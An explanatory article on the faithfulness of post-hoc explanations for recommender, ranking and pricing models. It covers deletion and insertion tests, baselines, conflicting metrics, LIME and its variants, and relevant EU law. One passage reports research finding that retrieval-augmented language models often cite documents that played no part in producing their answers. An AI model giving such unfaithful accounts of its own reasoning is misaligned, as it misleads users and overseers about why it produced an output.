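# Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Explanations for Ranking and Pricing Models

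## Ranking models, pricing models and explanations added afterwards

A post-hoc explanation is an account of a model's output that a separate method produces after training, without changing the model. Streaming services, online shops, search engines and insurers use models to decide what people see first and what they pay. These models are functions with adjustable numbers, called parameters, which training sets so that the outputs fit past data. A large model has millions of parameters, and nobody can tell by reading them why the model ranked one film above another, so engineers often use post-hoc explanations. These explanations can sound right without matching what the model computed.

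### From input to output

A recommender takes a record of what one person has done and returns a score for every item in a catalogue. *Fidelity-Aware Recommendation Explanations via Stochastic Path Integration* (Barkan, Schein and colleagues, 2026) describes a user's history as a list x of zeros and ones, one for each of the n items in the catalogue. Position i holds a 1 if the user has interacted with item i, for example by watching or buying it. The model f turns x into n scores between 0 and 1, each predicting how well an item suits that user. The service then shows the items with the highest scores, usually leaving out those the user already has. In a catalogue of 10,000 films, someone who has seen 40 is represented by 40 ones and 9,960 zeros. A zero may mean that the person dislikes the film or has never come across it. Modern recommenders still use the zeros, as Barkan and colleagues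 point out, so an explanation that names only watched films can leave out part of what the model used.

A learning-to-rank model scores a set of candidates, such as the products that match a search for "running shoes", and the system sorts them by score. Each product is described by a feature vector, a list of numbers that might include how well the title matches the query, the price, the average review and the share of past viewers who clicked. Engineers train the model on past clicks or human judgements of relevance. In most designs, they choose the parameters that put better candidates higher, regardless of the score values. The scores therefore have no unit, and adding 5 to all of them doesn't change the order of the results. A product can also drop from third place to sixth with its own score unchanged if three higher-scoring products join the list.

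A pricing system combines a model that predicts demand or cost with a price rule that turns the prediction into the amount charged. For example, a motor insurer's model might use a driver's age, car, postcode and claims record to predict 0.05 claims a year at an average of €4,000 each, an expected cost of €200. The price rule adds 30 per cent for expenses and profit, which brings the price to €260. It then caps the renewal at 10 per cent above last year's premium of €220, so the driver pays €242. A hotel's model might instead forecast demand of 50 bookings at €80, 40 at €100 and 28 at €120. If each occupied room costs the hotel €30, bookings times margin come to €2,500, €2,800 and €2,520, so the price rule chooses €100. In both cases, an explanation of the forecast alone does not explain the price, because it leaves out the price rule.

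### Explanation, faithfulness and plausibility

Early recommender systems were easier to explain because they recommended items resembling those a customer had already liked (Zhang and Chen, 2020, *Explainable Recommendation*). "Similar to items you liked" could be both the explanation shown on screen and a fair summary of the algorithm. In the late 2000s, matrix factorisation took over much of the field. It describes each user and each item by a short list of learned numbers, called latent factors, and combines the two lists into a score. The factors have no intuitive meaning, and Zhang and Chen remark that customers would hardly accept being told only that an item scored higher.

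Some researchers built models whose decision mechanism a person can follow. Others kept a black-box model and built a separate explainer to run after the decision, which is the post-hoc approach. Zhang and Chen compare the two approaches to how people sometimes reason their way to a decision and sometimes decide first and look for a justification later. A justification found later may not be what produced the decision, and post-hoc explanations carry the same risk.

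Many post-hoc methods return an attribution, which assigns each input a number for its contribution to an output. For a recommender, this is one number for each item in the catalogue. A local surrogate produces these numbers from a simple model, often a weighted sum, fitted to imitate the complex model near one input. Shapley values, an idea from game theory, average a feature's marginal contribution over all orders in which features can be added. Some neural networks have attention weights, shares between 0 and 1 that determine how much of one input's representation is mixed into another's, and people often display these as if they were attributions. A counterfactual explanation instead gives a smallest set of input changes that would have changed the decision.

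Faithfulness, which many papers call fidelity, is the degree to which an explanation reflects how the model actually reached its output. Plausibility is the degree to which an explanation seems right to a person, whether or not it is faithful. For example, a bookshop's recommender might put a gardening manual at the top of a customer's page with the note "because you bought a book about roses". The manual's score is 0.81, and deleting the rose book from the customer's history only lowers it to 0.80. Deleting a phone charger instead lowers the score to 0.35. The customer bought the charger in a spring sale where thousands of other people bought both the charger and the manual. The note seems obvious to the customer, but it is unfaithful because the model's score depends far more on the charger than on the rose book.

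The same split appears in language models that answer questions and cite retrieved documents in support, which Wallat, Heuss and colleagues (2024) studied in *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions*. Asked for the capital of Germany, a model may produce "Berlin" from its training alone and then attach a document that agrees. The citation is correct because the document supports the answer, but unfaithful because the document played no part in producing it. A reader cannot tell, because a faithful citation would look the same. In their experiments, on models of that time, up to 57 per cent of citations were unfaithful.

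Wallat and colleagues define a faithful citation as one whose document both supports the statement and causally affects it. For ranking and pricing models, it is better to define faithfulness without requiring the explanation to be true of the world. A model may have learned something false about customers, and a faithful explanation has to include it.

### Three things an explanation can be true of

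Faithfulness has no agreed formal definition, partly because an explanation can describe the model's input-output behaviour, its internal computation, or the world that produced the data. Wallat and colleagues note that authors often use their own ad hoc definitions.

"Without the charger, the manual would have scored 0.35" is a statement about the model's input-output behaviour, so anyone who can run the model can check it without knowing what happens inside.

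A statement about a model's internal computation describes the steps between input and output, and the outputs alone do not show whether it is correct. For example, a small recommender might give an item a score of 1 if the customer has bought both A and B, and 0 otherwise. One programmer could multiply the two inputs (1 for bought, 0 for not bought), another could take the smaller, and a third could look up the answer in a four-row table. The three programs give the same score for every possible customer, so nobody can tell them apart by feeding in purchase histories and reading the scores.

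Local surrogates and Shapley values rely on how a model's output changes when its input does. Suppose a customer who has bought both A and B is compared with an empty purchase history. If A is added first, it contributes 0 and B then contributes 1; if B is added first, the contributions swap. Averaging over the two orders gives each item a Shapley value of 0.5, whichever of the three programs is running. Surrogates and Shapley values can therefore at best establish input-output behaviour, and they can fail to do even that, for instance when the surrogate imitates the model badly.

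In an attention map, a large weight shows only that the network mixed in a large share of one representation at one point. Later steps may amplify that contribution, cancel it or leave it unused, and the weight alone does not show which. People often treat the map as a record of the network's internal computation, saying that the network "looked at" the charger, because the weights are part of that computation.

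Managers and customers usually care about the third object, the world. Suppose the hotel has always charged more in August, when it fills up anyway. A model trained on its records, with no input for the season, may predict more bookings at higher prices. An attribution that credits the high price with six extra bookings is then faithful to the model but wrong about travellers, and a manager who raises the February price because of it will lose guests. Conversely, the bookshop's note may be right about the customer, who may want the manual because of a love of roses, but it is still false of the model. Tests of faithfulness cannot settle questions about customers, which require evidence from customers, such as an experiment that varies the price at random.

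Published definitions of fidelity do not always match how it is measured. Barkan and colleagues define fidelity as how accurately an explanation reflects a model's "true reasoning", which suggests internal computation. But they measure it with a form of deletion test, masking items in a user's history and recording how the recommended item's rank or score changes. This test gives evidence about input-output behaviour.

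### Who asks for explanations

Developers want explanations to find faults, auditors to check what an operator has declared, sellers to learn why their product ranks low, and customers to learn why they got a particular offer or price. EU law requires explanations for several of these groups. Article 27 of the Digital Services Act (adopted text, Council of the EU, 2022) obliges online platforms to set out the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in plain language in their terms and conditions. These include at least the most significant criteria for suggesting something to a user and the reasons for their relative importance, but not the numbers a model has learned. One general description is enough, so Article 27 does not entitle users to a reason for each recommendation. Under Article 40, very large platforms must also explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of their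 algorithmic systems when regulators ask. Article 5 of the EU's platform-to-business regulation requires separate ranking disclosures for sellers. The law firm Pinsent Masons describes that regulation as protecting business users only. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* reports a Council negotiating position that would repeal parts of it.

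Regulators have begun to use the recommender rules. The European Commission's *Commission launches investigation into Shein under the Digital Services Act* (2026) lists the transparency of Shein's recommender systems among the grounds for formal proceedings against the online retailer.

The main authority on decisions about one person is the EU Court of Justice's ruling of 27 February 2025 in case C-203/22. According to the Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), an Austrian mobile operator refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found her credit standing insufficient. The Court held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles such a person to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" that lets her understand which of her data the system used and how. In its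 digest of the judgment, the Court adds that a complex formula or a detailed description of every step is not enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A company that claims trade secrecy must give the information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

The words "actually applied" require an explanation to be faithful and, read literally, to describe something about the internal procedure. Yet the Court also allowed that it may be enough to tell the person to what extent different data would have led to a different result. That is a counterfactual statement about input-output behaviour, which an auditor can check by running the model. The bookshop's note about roses would not satisfy either reading.

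The case concerned credit. The same right applies to a personalised price only if the price counts as an automated decision under the GDPR. The European Commission proposed a Digital Fairness Act on 11 November 2026. According to A&O Shearman's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026), it would prohibit pricing based on profiling where that is reasonably likely to harm vulnerable consumers or people the trader knows with reasonable certainty to be minors. A companion proposal, summarised in National Law Review's *The Commission’s Consumer Package*, would let the Commission demand explanations of algorithms during on-site inspections. Both proposals still have to go through the European Parliament and the Council.

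## How faithfulness is measured

An auditor can check the bookshop's note about roses by deleting the rose book from the customer's history and running the recommender again. Most published measures of faithfulness build on this test. They differ in how much researchers delete, what they replace it with, and which change in the output they measure. These choices can determine whether an explanation passes.

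### Deleting inputs and keeping them

A deletion test removes the inputs that an explanation calls important and measures how far the model's output moves. Its counterpart keeps those inputs and removes everything else. The usual names for the two versions come from a 2020 benchmark for language models by DeYoung and colleagues. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) restate them in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, for a model score s, an input x and a set R of inputs that the explanation names:

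comprehensiveness = s(x) − s(x without R)

sufficiency = s(x) − s(R alone)

A good explanation has high comprehensiveness, meaning that the model's score falls a lot when the inputs it names are removed. It also has low sufficiency, meaning that those inputs alone nearly reproduce the original score.

Suppose an outdoor shop's recommender ranks a headlamp first for a customer. The model gives the headlamp a score of 0.10 for an empty history and adds a fixed amount for each of the customer's five purchases: 0.30 for a tent, 0.20 for a stove, 0.15 for a rain jacket, 0.10 for a cookbook and −0.05 for a crime novel. The total is 0.80. One explanation lists the tent and the stove. Deleting them lowers the score to 0.30, so comprehensiveness is 0.50. Keeping only them gives a score of 0.60, so sufficiency is 0.20. Another explanation lists the jacket and the cookbook. Its comprehensiveness is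 0.25 and its sufficiency is 0.45, so it is less faithful by both measures.

In this shop the two measures have to agree because each purchase adds a fixed amount. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency always sum to 0.70, the difference between the scores for the full history and an empty one. Most recommenders are not sums. If the model gave 0.80 to anyone who had bought a tent or a stove, deleting the tent would change nothing because the stove would remain. An explanation naming only the tent would then be rated perfect on sufficiency but worthless on comprehensiveness. If the model required both purchases, deleting the tent would remove the whole score, although the tent alone adds nothing.

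Researchers often delete inputs one at a time, in the order the explanation ranks them, and average the resulting scores. With the order tent, stove, jacket, cookbook, novel, the headlamp's score goes to 0.50, 0.30, 0.15, 0.05 and 0.10, an average of 0.22. A lower average is better because it means the explanation ranked the most influential items early. The insertion test instead adds items to an empty history, and a faster rise in the score is better.

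### Versions for recommenders

Customers see a list and not the scores behind it, so tests for recommenders usually track an item's rank as well as its score. An item's score can fall without changing its rank. If deleting the tent also lowers the scores of camping chairs and water filters, the headlamp may stay first with a much lower score. In *Counterfactual Explainable Recommendation*, Tan, Xu and colleagues (2021) reported a probability of necessity (how often an item leaves the list when the features named in the explanation are removed) and a probability of sufficiency (how often it stays when only those features are kept).

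*A Counterfactual Framework for Learning and Evaluating Explanations for Recommender Systems* (Barkan, Bogina and colleagues, 2024) introduced the metrics that later work builds on, along with a method called Learning to eXplain Recommendations (LXR). LXR is a second model that scores each item in a user's history by how much it supports a given recommendation. The recommender stays fixed while LXR trains, and training rewards LXR when deleting its top-scored items pushes the recommendation down.

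To test an explanation, researchers delete the user's history in T equal steps, starting with the items the explanation ranks highest, and check after each step whether the recommended item is still in the top K. *From Top-1 to Top-K* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) gives the formula for this metric, POS-P, as the number of steps after which the item is still in the top K, divided by T. Suppose the history is deleted in five steps, and a recommended headlamp stays in the top ten when the tent is deleted but drops out for good when the stove is deleted next. POS-P is then 1/5. Low values are good. NEG-P starts with the items ranked lowest, whose loss should not matter, so high values are good. For a whole list, Nguyen and colleagues count how many of the original K items remain.

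LXR has an advantage on such metrics because it trains on the same kind of deletion. Barkan and colleagues' SPINRec produces several candidate explanations and keeps the one with the best fidelity score. A good result for either method shows that it finds effective deletions, but is not independent evidence of faithfulness.

In *Refining Fidelity Metrics for Explainable Recommendations* (2025), Baklanov, Bogina and colleagues, three of whom had worked on LXR, found three faults in metrics of this kind. One is that the metrics mix items that support a recommendation with items that count against it. For example, the crime novel lowers the headlamp's score, so deleting the novel raises the score, and an average over the whole history includes that rise. The corrected metrics leave out opposing items.

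Averaging over entire histories is itself a fault, because a shop has room to show only one or two reasons. Suppose one explanation ranks the five purchases tent, novel, cookbook, jacket, stove, and another ranks them stove, tent, jacket, cookbook, novel. The headlamp's average score as purchases are deleted in order is 0.38 for the first ranking and 0.24 for the second, so the second wins with its lower average. But if the page shows a single reason, the tent is the better one, because deleting it lowers the headlamp's score to 0.50, while deleting the stove lowers it only to 0.60. Baklanov and colleagues therefore score a short explanation of fixed length.

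Their last objection is to deleting a fixed percentage of each history. The practice comes from computer vision, where images usually have the same number of pixels. Customer histories vary in length, so deleting a tenth removes 2 items for a customer with 20 purchases and 50 for a customer with 500. The datasets in *Counterfactual Profile Perturbations for Recommendation Explanations* (Varasteh, McKinnie and Burke, 2026) average about 95 films per user on MovieLens and 27 items per user on Yahoo Music, so deleting the same percentage is a much harsher test on one dataset than on the other.

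The corrected metrics delete the same number of items for every user, and Barkan and colleagues use two, three or four. One metric is the share of its score that the recommended item keeps. Deleting the tent and the stove lowers the headlamp's score from 0.80 to 0.30, so it keeps 37.5 per cent. Another metric is 1/log₂(1 + rank), which is 1 if the item is still first, 0.5 if it falls to third and 0.29 if it falls to tenth.

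Four deletions may be too few to dislodge many recommendations. Varasteh and colleagues re-ran LXR and counted how many items they had to delete, in the explanation's order, before the recommended item fell ten places. For a version of LXR trained on the whole top ten, the average ranged from 6 to 28 items, depending on the data and the recommender. The researchers suspect that users would struggle with more than five items.

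Their average covers only users for whom some number of deletions works, so they also report the share of such users, called coverage. When they barred the 15 per cent most popular items from explanations, the average for one recommender on the Yahoo data fell from 6 to 3, an apparent improvement, but coverage fell from 98 to 33 per cent.

The same study found that very different sets of items can pass. For another recommender on the Yahoo data, two explainers needed 7 and 10 deletions on average, and their lists overlapped by only 0.16, where 1 means identical lists. The wording "because you bought" suggests a single reason for the recommendation, but both explanations correctly describe what deletion does, and neither is the only reason.

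### Off-distribution inputs and retraining

Training shapes a model's outputs only for inputs that resemble its training data. Deleting a feature can create an input unlike that data, and the model's score on it may be close to arbitrary. Suppose an auditor removes a driver's age from the input to an insurer's model by setting it to 0, but leaves twelve claim-free years in place. If the predicted cost rises by €300, the deletion test cannot show whether age is very important to the model or the model just behaves oddly on an impossible combination of age and driving record.

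This problem is probably smaller for recommenders, since a shortened history could belong to a newer customer. But explanations tend to name related items, and deleting those together can leave an unusual history. Varasteh and colleagues give the example of a science-fiction fan who is told that the recommendation of *Interstellar* depended on *Star Wars*, *The Matrix*, *Blade Runner* and *2001* being in the profile. They point out that someone who had seen none of the four would have very different taste. A history full of other science fiction but without these films is also likely to be rare in the training data.

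Faithfulness tests that start from an empty input are more affected by off-distribution inputs. *Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, dated June 2024, appeared online in December 2025) measured this for image classifiers. In insertion tests, 80 per cent of the score came from off-distribution images, whereas in deletion tests 80 per cent came before the images went off-distribution.

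Hooker and colleagues proposed a remedy in 2019 called "remove and retrain" (ROAR). They replace the features that an explanation ranks highest with an uninformative value in every training and test example, then train a new model from scratch, so that the replacement values it is tested on also appear in its training data. If accuracy falls much further than it does after random features are removed, the explanation identified information that the task needs.

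ROAR takes a lot of computation because it requires retraining the model. Comparing six explanation methods at five levels of removal, with three training runs each, takes 90 trainings. A more serious problem is that ROAR tests the retrained models rather than the one being explained. Suppose postcode and income carry the same information about claims, and an insurer's model uses only the postcode. A model retrained without the postcode can use income instead and lose almost no accuracy, so ROAR would give a low score to an explanation that correctly identified the postcode. ROAR measures how much information the features hold about the task, which is only indirect evidence about the original model.

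*Counterfactually Evaluating Explanations in Recommender Systems* (2022) tests an explanation by deleting the items it names from one user's training data, retraining the recommender and checking whether that user still gets the recommendation. The result includes the items' effect during training, which an ordinary deletion test misses, but each explanation requires a separate retraining.

### The value that stands in for a removed input

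An item can be removed from a purchase history by setting it to 0, which already means the customer never bought it. A driver's age or mileage has no value that means "absent", so the tester has to choose a baseline to replace it. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) lists common choices, including zero, the population average and values drawn from the training data.

The choice of baseline can reverse the result even when the model is transparent. Suppose an insurer predicts a yearly cost of €50, plus €0.01 per kilometre driven, plus €20 per penalty point. For a driver who covers 12,000 km and has three points, the predicted cost is €230. With zero as the baseline, removing the mileage lowers the prediction by €120 and removing the points lowers it by €60, so an explanation that ranks mileage first does better on a deletion test. If the baseline is instead an average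 driver, with 11,000 km and half a point, the drops are €10 and €50, and an explanation that ranks the points first does better. Both results are correct, but the first measures each feature against zero and the second measures it against a typical customer.

Picard and colleagues showed the same thing at scale. They used the deletion test to score more than 15 attribution methods for an image classifier on over 2,000 images, then repeated the scoring with different baselines, including black pixels, average colours, random noise and shuffled patches. The ranking of the methods changed with the baseline, so a researcher could make a favoured method look better by choosing a suitable baseline.

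They also proved this for linear models, where the output is a weighted sum of the inputs. Setting input i to zero changes the output by its weight times its value, wᵢxᵢ, so methods that rank inputs by that product get the best possible deletion score. Adding random noise to the input changes the output by an amount that depends on wᵢ alone, so methods that report only the weight score best on that test.

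A good baseline should remove information without producing an off-distribution input. Picard and colleagues found that none of the existing baselines they tested did both. For each model, they instead generate a baseline image that makes the network's second-to-last layer output zeros. This improves the trade-off between the two goals, but they designed the method for images.

Researchers have also applied the image tests to tables of customer-style data, which pricing models use as input. In *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026) reshaped each record so that the testing software treated its features as pixels, then replaced the features one by one with a baseline. Across 32 datasets, explanation quality depended mainly on the complexity of the data and the distribution of the features, not on whether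 the model predicted well. Scores from two pricing datasets are therefore hard to compare, even with the same method and test.

### When accepted tests disagree

Sarpong and Commey note that evaluations on the same benchmarks have reached incompatible conclusions about which method is most faithful. Shanklin and colleagues (November 2026) show that some of this disagreement is inherent in the measures. They call two measures *rank-non-equivalent* if, for at least one model score and one input, the measures put two explanations of the same output in opposite order.

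Their proof compares comprehensiveness and sufficiency with a third measure, explanation infidelity, which is the average squared difference between the score change an attribution predicts when the input is changed and the change that occurs. The example has four binary features and a score of 20 when all four are on. Deleting a single feature lowers the score by 12, 3, 2 or 1, depending on the feature. Three explanations assign different values to the features. The comprehensiveness test deletes each explanation's top two features, and the sufficiency test keeps only those two.

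| Explanation | Numbers for features 1 to 4 | Top two | Score without them | Score with only them | Comprehensiveness (high is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Infidelity (low is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | 6 | 1 | 14 | 19 | 0 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 5 | 7 | 15 | **13** | 25.5 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 1 | 6 | **19** | 14 | 28 |

Sufficiency ranks explanation B above C, while comprehensiveness reverses that order. Explanation A ranks last on both, although it predicts the effect of every single deletion exactly. This happens even though switching a feature on never lowers the model's score, because the features interact, so the effect of deleting two together differs from the sum of the effects of deleting each alone.

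Shanklin and colleagues conclude that looking for the one correct measure cannot settle such a conflict. A list of purchases can mean "without these, the shop would not have recommended the headlamp" or "these were enough to get it recommended", and each claim needs its own test. A vendor who reports a single fidelity score has chosen one of these claims, and usually a baseline as well, so the score means little unless the vendor states both.

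The intended use of an explanation can help determine which test to choose. US lenders who refuse credit must state their principal reasons, and researchers at Wells Fargo proposed selecting them with a form of Shapley value. Shanklin and colleagues imagine an applicant whose short credit history and heavy use of available credit add 4 points to the risk score, but only in combination. Missed payments add 3 points and recent credit enquiries add 2.5. The Shapley method assigns 2 points to each of the two combined factors, so a notice with room for two reasons would list the missed payments and the enquiries. Yet correcting either of the combined factors would remove all 4 points, more than any other single correction. If the figure for credit use were a clerical error, the applicant would have no reason to check it.

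Testing one correction at a time can miss faults that affect the result. If a lender adds a penalty when either of two faults is present and an applicant has both, correcting only one leaves the penalty in place. Testing each correction separately would therefore wrongly suggest that neither fault matters.

### Testing on a model whose rule is known

Another approach is to test an explanation method on a model whose workings are already known. A researcher might write a recommender that suggests a headlamp only to customers who have bought both a tent and a stove, then check whether the method identifies those two items. The researcher can compare the explanation directly with the rule, rather than deleting inputs to infer which ones matter.

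Models with known rules can also be used to check the metrics themselves. Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, did this for language models that explain their answers in words. They edited what a model treats as fact, so that one version gave Berlin as the capital of France and another gave London. Both versions should answer no when asked whether Paris is the capital, but for different reasons, so each version's reason is unfaithful for the other. A working metric should score the tested model's own reason higher than the other version's, and guessing would get half the pairs right. Across two models and four kinds of task, all seven metrics they tried often did no better than guessing. Metrics that gave a graded score did better than those that gave only a yes or no. These metrics judge written explanations, so the result does not transfer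 directly to deletion tests on attributions, but it shows that a metric can be in use without anyone having checked that it detects unfaithfulness.

An explanation method's success on a known rule is weaker evidence than its failure. A local surrogate that fits a weighted sum will recover a rule that is a weighted sum, because the rule has the form the method assumes. The surrogate may still fail on a large recommender, which has thousands of correlated inputs that interact. Knowing the rule also doesn't always determine the right explanation. The insurer's formula above is fully known, but whether mileage or penalty points should come first still depends on the baseline. If the researcher trains a network on data generated by a rule, instead of writing the rule in directly, the network may have learned a different rule that fits the same data. An explanation that misses the intended rule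 could then be faithful to the network.

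## Local surrogate models for a single recommendation

A model too complex to summarise as a whole can still behave simply around one customer. Local surrogates rely on this, imitating the model only for inputs close to that customer's. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) introduced the best-known local surrogate method, LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME is model-agnostic in that it only needs to run the model, so it can in principle explain a recommender, a search ranker or a pricing model.

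### How LIME works

LIME first rewrites the input in a form that a person can read, usually a list of zeros and ones showing which components are present. The components of a review are its words, and those of a purchase history are the purchases. LIME then takes five steps:

1. It makes several thousand variants of the input by switching off random sets of components.
2. It runs the model on each variant and records the output.
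3. It gives each variant a weight, which is larger for variants closer to the original.
4. It fits a weighted sum with at most K non-zero coefficients to the recorded outputs.
5. It presents those coefficients as the explanation.

In symbols, LIME explains the output for an input x by choosing the surrogate g that minimises

L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L(f, g, πₓ) = Σ πₓ(z) · (f(z) − g(z′))²

Here f is the model, z′ is a variant written as zeros and ones, and z is the same variant in the model's own input format. The sum runs over all the variants. The surrogate's output g(z′) is a weighted sum of the entries of z′, to which the software adds a constant. L is small when the surrogate's outputs are close to the model's. The weight πₓ(z) = exp(−D(x, z)²/σ²) shrinks as the distance D between x and z grows, and the kernel width σ sets how quickly. Ω(g) limits complexity by being zero if g has at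 most K non-zero coefficients and infinite otherwise. Trying every set of K components would take too long, so LIME selects K components with the lasso, a form of regression that pushes small coefficients to zero, and then fits their coefficients by least squares.

For the outdoor shop's recommender, which adds a fixed amount to the headlamp's score for each purchase, LIME with K = 5 returns exactly those amounts. It is less faithful if the model instead gives the headlamp a score of 0.80 for anyone who has bought a tent or a stove and 0 for everyone else. When all four combinations of tent and stove have equal weight, each item gets a coefficient of 0.40, and the surrogate gives a score of 1.00 instead of 0.80 for a customer with both items. When only histories missing at most one of the two items have weight, both coefficients are 0 because the model's score is 0.80 for all of those histories.

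Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that a model may be so non-linear, even close to the input, that no faithful weighted sum exists. They suggested measuring the surrogate's fit on the variants and showing it to the user. They also restricted classifiers of book and DVD reviews to at most ten words per review and tested LIME on them. LIME recovered more than 90 per cent of the words the classifiers used.

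### The width of the neighbourhood

The kernel width can change even the sign of a coefficient. Suppose an insurer's model predicts yearly claims cost from the driver's age alone. The cost falls by €20 for each year of age up to 55, where it is €200, and then rises by €5 a year. A 60-year-old, whose predicted cost is €225, asks how age affects it. The right local answer is that each extra year adds €5. Suppose LIME samples four ages:

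| Sampled age | Predicted cost | Weight if σ = 5 | Weight if σ = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | €500 | 0.0000001 | 0.37 |
| 58 | €215 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| 62 | €235 | 0.85 | 0.99 |
| 80 | €325 | 0.0000001 | 0.37 |

With σ = 5, only the ages 58 and 62 matter, and the fitted line rises by €5 a year. With σ = 20, the high cost at age 40 makes the line slope downward. Because the samples lie symmetrically around 60, the slope is Σπdf / Σπd², where d is the sampled age minus 60. This equals −1,248/302, or −€4.13 a year. The explanation would imply that getting older makes the driver's insurance cheaper, although the predicted cost will go up at the next birthday. The poor fit gives some warning, since the σ = 20 line predicts €276 for this driver instead of €225.

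Poyiadzi, Renard and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding surrogate explanations*, fitted local surrogates to a neural network trained on two interlocking half-moons of points. One feature's coefficient was positive in the widest neighbourhood and negative in narrower ones. They recommend fitting surrogates over a range of widths and looking at how the coefficients change, instead of trusting one preset width. Narrower neighbourhoods usually allow a better fit, but the explanation then covers fewer cases.

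LIME's standard software tends to use a wide neighbourhood. For tabular data, it draws samples from a normal distribution with the mean and spread of the whole dataset, regardless of which customer is being explained, and relies on the weights to make the surrogate local. Laugel, Renard and colleagues (2018), in *Defining Locality for Surrogates in Post-hoc Interpretability*, showed that the weights may not be enough. They trained a random forest, a model that averages many decision trees, on half-moon data and used LIME to explain its predictions at three points. The forest's decision boundary ran in different directions near the three points, but LIME's lines all had similar slopes, which showed that the surrogates had captured the overall trend and missed the local boundary.

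Laugel and colleagues drew new points from a small ball around each input and checked how well the surrogate reproduced the model's classifications there. On the half-moons data and four real datasets, LIME's average score ranged from 0.64 to 0.89, where 1 is perfect. On credit data it was 0.67, and choosing a better kernel width raised it only to 0.70. They then searched outwards from each input until the model's decision changed, and fitted the surrogate to points sampled there instead. This raised the score on the credit data to 0.85 and the range across all five datasets to 0.79–0.98.

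That remedy searches for a decision boundary, so it suits yes-or-no decisions such as whether to refuse credit, but not prices or recommendation scores, which have no such boundary. Shrinking the neighbourhood instead leaves few samples with any weight, so the coefficients depend heavily on which ones LIME happened to draw. A random forest's output also changes in steps, so in a small enough neighbourhood it is usually flat and every coefficient is 0.

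### Surrogates that can bend

Another response is to give up the straight line. Shrestha, Dubey and Liu (2025), in *Beyond Linear Surrogates*, proposed HF-LIME, which samples directly from a ball around the input and fits a surrogate made of straight pieces. Its building blocks are hinge functions, which are zero on one side of a chosen point and rise steadily on the other. Two hinges describe the insurer's model exactly:

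cost = 200 + 20 · max(0, 55 − age) + 5 · max(0, age − 55)

The researchers compared HF-LIME with LIME and with LEMON, an earlier method that also samples from a ball but keeps the linear surrogate. They used five tabular datasets, three types of classifier and six kernel widths, and measured the error between surrogate and model at 50,000 new points around each input. On average, HF-LIME's error was 64.8 per cent lower than LIME's and 32 per cent lower than LEMON's. LEMON's was already 47 per cent lower than LIME's, so most of the gain came from better sampling rather than from the bends in HF-LIME's surrogate. However, for a neural network on breast cancer data at LIME's default width, HF-LIME's error was 0.287, higher than LEMON's 0.228.

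This is a real improvement in surrogate fit, but Shrestha and colleagues did not test any recommenders or whether the resulting attributions were right. HF-LIME combines the coefficients of all hinges that involve a feature into one number. If it added the two coefficients in the insurer's formula, age would get 25, which is not the slope at any age. An explanation that keeps the hinges separate avoids this, but it is harder to read than a list of coefficients.

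### What changes for users and items

LIME needs input components that it can switch off. Many recommenders, including those based on matrix factorisation, take only a user identifier and an item identifier, neither of which has parts to switch off. LIME could change the user's past ratings instead, but the result would be a new user for whom the model has learned no latent factors. Chanson, Labroche and Verdeaux (2021), in *Towards Local Post-hoc Recommender Systems Explanations*, point out that the designer has to decide again what counts as a feature, what counts as a small change, and how the recommender can score the changed input.

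*Towards explaining recommendations through local surrogate models* (Nóbrega and Marinho, 2019) presented LIME-RS, an adaptation of LIME. In its main mode, it keeps the user fixed and varies the item. To explain why a viewer was offered *The Matrix*, it samples other films from the catalogue, choosing popular films more often, and uses the recommender to score each one for that viewer. It then fits a weighted sum to these scores, using film features such as genre, and presents the features with the largest coefficients. Rank-LIME uses a similar method to explain the order of a whole list.

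LIME-RS uses only real films because changing a film's features could produce nonsense. *Adherence and Constancy in LIME-RS Explanations for Recommendation* (Anelli, Bellogín and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of turning *The Matrix* into a western. Using real films avoids such off-distribution inputs but changes what the coefficients mean. Suppose the recommender predicts that a viewer would give two sampled science-fiction films 4.6 and 4.2 stars, and two dramas 3.1 and 2.9. If the films are weighted equally, science fiction gets a coefficient of 1.4 stars relative to drama. This correctly describes how the predicted scores differ between those films, but it does not show that changing the genre of *The Matrix* would change its score. The recommender may have no information about genres at all.

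The locality problem also occurs here in a new form. Chanson and colleagues used LIME-RS to explain a matrix factorisation model trained on MovieLens, a standard set of film ratings. The surrogate missed the model's predicted rating by an average of 0.39 stars for random pairs of user and film, but by 1.59 stars for the film that the model ranked first for a user. Most of the sampled films have lower scores than the top recommendation, so the surrogate learns little about films like it. But viewers are most likely to ask about the top recommendation. Their own method, LIRE, makes small changes to the user's ratings and estimates latent factors for the altered user. It reduced the error for top-ranked films to 0.89 stars, but did no better than LIME-RS on random pairs.

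### Repeatability and matching genres

LIME and LIME-RS both sample at random, so two runs on the same recommendation can give different explanations. *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) warned LIME users not to overlook this uncertainty. The analyst's choices add to the uncertainty. *On the Bias-Variance Characteristics of LIME and SHAP* (2022), a study of film recommendations, lists the sampling strategy, the definition of the neighbourhood and the type of surrogate among the settings that strongly influence the result.

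Anelli and colleagues measured how much LIME-RS explanations vary between runs. They tested two simple recommenders that use film attributes, on two MovieLens datasets and one from Yahoo! Movies. Attribute Item-kNN combines similarities between films with users' ratings. The vector space model (VSM) describes users and films by the same attributes and recommends the films that best match the user. For each user, the researchers explained the top recommendation ten times with different random seeds and sorted the genres by their coefficients.

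Constancy at position k is the share of the ten runs in which the most frequent genre at that position appears there, averaged over users. If "thriller" comes first in seven of the ten runs, that user's constancy at position 1 is 0.7. Adherence compares the explanation with the film's listed genres. The published score is the share of explanations in which none of the top k genres belongs to the film, so lower is better, despite the name.

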